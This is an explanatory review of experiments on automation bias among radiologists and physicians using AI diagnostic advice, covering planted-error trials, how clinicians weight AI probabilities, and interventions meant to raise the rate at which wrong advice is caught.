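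Most experiments can't distinguish errors caused by the AI from errors clinicians would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

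*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known radiology experiment using deliberately wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, the standard categories for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

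The last column of the table combines the two reported figures for those 40 images.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced group did as well. All three groups also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

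The middle column gives a minimum for the catch rate, because a reader can reject a wrong category and choose another wrong one. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. In a clinic, that mistake could lead to needless tests.

Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the wrongly labeled images wrong. Every reading came with an AI suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors the suggestions caused. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller study that did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The AI had wrongly marked harmless features on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated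 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it was 63% both times. Each group supplied only 30 readings under each condition, so the experts' result is weak evidence that experience protects completely against wrong AI marks.

### A probability instead of a verdict

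Real diagnostic software often gives a probability, which a doctor can't simply accept or reject. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues ran the largest experiment on how radiologists use these probabilities, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and received only the image. The radiologists read some cases with the image alone and others also with the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

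In two of the experiment's three designs, the same radiologist read the same patient both with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. Another group of 35 read each patient first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists at another hospital as the correct answer.

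The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Adding the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal reader who combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

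Agarwal and colleagues explain the missing improvement with a model of how a reader should revise an estimate. It uses odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(reader's own odds)

The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is if the patient has the disease than if he doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues use b for the weight a radiologist gives this evidence and d for the weight he gives his own assessment. Both equal 1 if he weighs everything correctly. They define automation bias as b greater than d, and automation neglect as b less than d. They estimate b at 0.26 and d at 0.87, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

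Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of her own, she should raise her estimate to 50%. With the estimated weights, ignoring a constant in the fitted equation, she raises it only to about 30%.

If a clinician's only mistake were giving the AI's opinion too little weight, the AI would be less helpful but never harmful, because she would still move her estimate in the right direction. The harm comes from treating the AI's opinion as independent of her own when both are based on the same image. Suppose a faint shadow raises both her estimate and the AI's, and the AI gives a 30% chance of disease. That is high for a typical patient, so she raises her estimate further. But she has already counted the shadow, and 30% may be lower than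 she should have expected from the AI given what she saw. In that case, the AI's prediction should lower her estimate.

The researchers sorted cases by what would happen to a radiologist who ignored this overlap. The radiologists' error, the gap between their estimate and the specialists' verdict, averaged 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Change in error when the AI was shown |
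|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no more than justified | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| Right direction, but further than justified | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, cancel out almost exactly. The AI helped most when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when its predictions were in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists perform worse on cases where they were confident without it that the patient was healthy.

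These readers seem to have trusted AI too little, while Dratsch's trusted it too much. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also reports automation neglect, though it draws partly on the same radiologists' data. The findings of too little and too much trust can both be true because Dratsch and colleagues measured how often people followed wrong advice, whereas Agarwal and colleagues measured whether people gave advice the weight it deserved overall. Someone can give a good tool too little weight in general and still follow some of its wrong advice. A bare category from a system that has just been right ten times in a row may also be more persuasive than a probability.

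### The AI, the radiologist or both

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should diagnose each case, given the AI's prediction. They compared the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction, and weighed errors against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 per patient.

If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence correctly, it would be best for the AI to handle the clear cases alone and for radiologists to handle the rest with its help. The radiologists studied didn't combine them correctly, so most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. When the AI was confident that a patient was healthy, seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate, but the AI alone was more accurate still, and radiologists didn't read faster with it. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than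 the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction.

Under this arrangement there are no overrides, because no radiologist both sees the AI's advice and makes the decision. A rule about which cases the AI may decide replaces human review of its output. The safety of that rule depends on how well the AI estimates its own uncertainty, since nobody would look at a case that it got wrong with high confidence.

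The researchers calculated this result from the readings they had collected, without running such a system. In practice, radiologists would know that they were receiving only cases the AI was uncertain about, which might change how they read them. The sample also included few patients whom the AI rated as very likely to be ill, so the calculation provides little evidence about such patients. Agarwal and colleagues add that if radiologists learned to combine the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI.

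### Language models with planted errors

Language models give fluent reasons for their advice, unlike tools that output only a category or a probability. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, which included evaluating their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

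| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 76.1% includes three cases with sound advice. If the physicians did as well on those as the group with unchanged advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors. Some of them never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. If those who didn't consult it did as well as the group with unchanged advice, those who did were right only about half the time when the advice was wrong. This is a rough guess, based on the trial's averages, at how often physicians caught the errors.

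The trial doesn't measure how much worse wrong advice is than no advice. The comparison group had ChatGPT's help in all six cases, so part of the gap comes from the other group losing that help in three of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were unaided. The Pakistani trial also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. It shows only that participants still made many errors after 20 hours of training.

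### Attempts to raise the catch rate

Dratsch suggested several safeguards in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2023). Software could show the probability of each output, users could learn how the system reasons, and hospitals could make users feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw probabilities but were no more accurate on average, and they did worse when the probabilities were in the middle range.

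A more elaborate display has had some success. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. Physicians with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

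The light in effect gave physicians a second opinion on each case, which works only if the other models don't make the same mistake. They are more likely to avoid an error that a researcher planted in one model's answer than one the model made itself, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The trial also introduced the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it can't show which of them helped.

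Explanations are the most popular proposal for helping clinicians reject wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups to diagnose 20 published cases each. One group worked without a language model. The others got GPT-4's advice, including its actual errors, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

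The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning did best. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without advice and 7.2 points higher than that of the group given only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped doctors notice when the model was wrong, but their figures on how often radiologists followed the advice don't clearly support this. The table gives ranges because the study reports separate figures for right and wrong explanations.

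| Format of advice | Model's diagnosis wrong | Catch rate | False-override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 25% | 69–75% | 10–19% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 35% | 20–37% | 12–25% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 70% | 6–9% |

Radiologists caught GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave only a diagnosis as when it also gave step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists less likely to reject correct advice and by making GPT-4 slightly more accurate. The researchers found no significant benefit from the reasoning in the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

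Doctors caught the model's errors less often when it gave them a ranked list, even though they usually consider several diagnoses themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The wrong answers at the top of the lists may also have been harder to recognize, since the model's errors differed between formats.

There is less evidence on asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis before they see the advice. Doctors in the German screening study did this, but the study can't show whether the order helped. The group of 35 in Agarwal's study also read each X-ray unaided before seeing the prediction, and the researchers report that their main findings were similar across the three designs. That suggests a first judgment isn't enough to make people combine evidence correctly. Making one may also reduce the benefit of good advice.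 Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterward.

### What review did to GPT-4's errors

Spitzer's figures for the group with step-by-step reasoning are complete enough to apply the filter formula from the first section. GPT-4 was wrong in 20% of cases, and the radiologists overrode 69.6% of its wrong diagnoses. A reasonable assumption for the false-override rate is 7.6%, midway between the 6.0% the study reports for wrong explanations and the 9.2% it reports for right ones.

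Out of 1,000 diagnoses, GPT-4 gets 200 wrong. The radiologists override 139 of these and accept the other 61, but they also override 61 of the 800 correct diagnoses. That leaves 122 errors instead of 200, so review appears to reduce errors by almost 40%.

But the formula is exact only when there are two options, and the radiologists had to type a diagnosis. If r is the share of rejected wrong diagnoses that they replaced with the right one, the share of errors after review is

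e − ecr + (1 − e)f

where e is the tool's error rate, c the catch rate and f the false-override rate. With these numbers, review helps only if r is more than about 44%. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. So r must have been lower than that, and the radiologists must have added at least as many errors as they removed.

Radiologists who received the advice did much better than the group without it, but their review didn't improve on the advice itself. A hospital could therefore take the experiment as evidence for using AI to help its doctors, but against relying on its doctors to check the AI.

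### Experiments and ordinary practice

In these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than most hospitals would tolerate. It was wrong for 30% of Dratsch's test images and for half of the cases that some of the Pakistani physicians saw. Doctors who see so many errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in practice, where a long run of good advice can make checking seem pointless. They may instead catch fewer, because they assume that researchers would not show them bad advice. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

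As with drug alerts, the same override rates would do more harm with a better tool. Suppose Spitzer's radiologists reviewed a model that was wrong in only 50 of 1,000 cases, and overrode right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. They would reject 35 of the 50 wrong diagnoses and 72 of the 950 right ones. Even if they replaced every rejected wrong diagnosis with the right one, errors would rise from 50 to 87. They would probably trust a better model more, as the radiologists reading lung scans came to do, and so reject fewer correct diagnoses. But they might then reject fewer wrong ones too.

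Low stakes are less of a concern in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, where paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference and participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. The physicians in Pakistan worked on invented cases, so they couldn't examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. In a hospital, any of these might expose a wrong recommendation before it did harm. But the physicians also had no other patients waiting and more than 12 minutes for each case, which is more time than many doctors get.
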